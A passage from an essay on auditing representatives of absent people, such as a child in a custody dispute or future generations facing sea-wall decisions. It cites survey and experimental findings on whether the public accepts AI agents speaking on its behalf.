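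The reviewer can check for that last problem by recruiting adults who grew up under different arrangements. If those who alternated weeks and those who lived mostly with one parent prefer the same advice, loyalty to their own upbringing probably doesn't explain the preference. With families' consent, the reviewer could also contact today's four-year-olds when they turn 18. By then the ratings will have shaped many years of advice, so their answers would help later children more than themselves.

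Nothing equivalent exists for people born after 2100, because no living adult has ever been in their position. A reviewer could interview people who live behind sea walls built a century ago. They know what it is like to inherit such a decision, but not how high the sea will be in 2150 or what people will want from the coast then. By the time anyone can ask the people concerned, the representative will be dead and the decision about the wall will be generations old.

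A reviewer can still audit the representative's forecasts over shorter periods. If a hydrologist predicts the repair costs of 50 existing sea walls over the next five years, the reviewer can later compare those predictions with the actual costs to see whether the hydrologist tends to overestimate or underestimate them. This is useful, but it tests only the factual forecasts behind the ratings, not the judgment of what future people would want.

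### Whether the public would accept software in the role

A language model could rate or argue for thousands of groups at little cost, but most people don't seem to want one to speak for them. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs international surveys about AI, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries. Only 9.5 per cent would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, and 26.6 per cent with one representing their arguments. When asked how community decisions should be made, only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide on their behalf and only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to, while 49.7 per cent wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues.

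They were also cautious about using AI to represent a whole community. Thirty-eight per cent would use it to find common ground whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5 per cent would base new policies or rules on the common ground it found.

A low opinion of AI doesn't fully explain this reluctance. In the same survey, 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives could. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes an earlier round, in which the figure was 38 per cent and about eight in ten people wanted an AI agent to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medicine. An agent acting for the four-year-old would have no suitable person to ask, since the parents are in dispute.

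The respondents are not typical of the world's population. The organisers recruited them online, and 67 per cent of those in the 2026 round were under 35. People who spend less time online may well be even less willing to let an AI represent them.

People who have tried such an agent seem to like it more. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide a budget among four AI policy priorities in three ways. In the first, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the second, the participant joined the agents' discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, 7.6 when they spoke for themselves and 6.1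 when the single AI wrote the budget. They judged the agents' discussion about as fair as the one they had joined.

The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure matches their results on a satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ten-point scale the agents closed only about half the gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but 80 per cent were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

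Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for an audit. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to design an agent may lead people to trust it too much. Participants developed agents to represent their household energy preferences, and the study was designed to compare each agent's survey answers with the person's own. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes plans for a similar check on "digital twins", models that simulate particular communities. Both methods use real survey answers as the standard, so they need people who can answer a survey.

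An applicant could therefore reasonably use an agent as a delegate of her own choosing, since she could brief it, correct it and replace it. The audit would show whether applicants' agents make the same choices as applicants. The public's reluctance is a reason to make this optional. In the experiment, people judged the fairness and accuracy of agents they had briefed themselves, which neither the child nor anyone born after 2100 can do.

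Whoever instructs an agent for absent people would also have considerable control over its influence. Anthis and colleagues ran 6,000 simulated discussions in which they varied the agents' instructions. On average, a group's final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent took part. Raising the agent's target message length from 5 words to 100 brought the budget about 3.4 points closer to the person's wishes, and making the agent as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible brought it about 3.1 points closer. A developer who wrote the instructions for a child's agent could greatly reduce the child's influence with a word limit.
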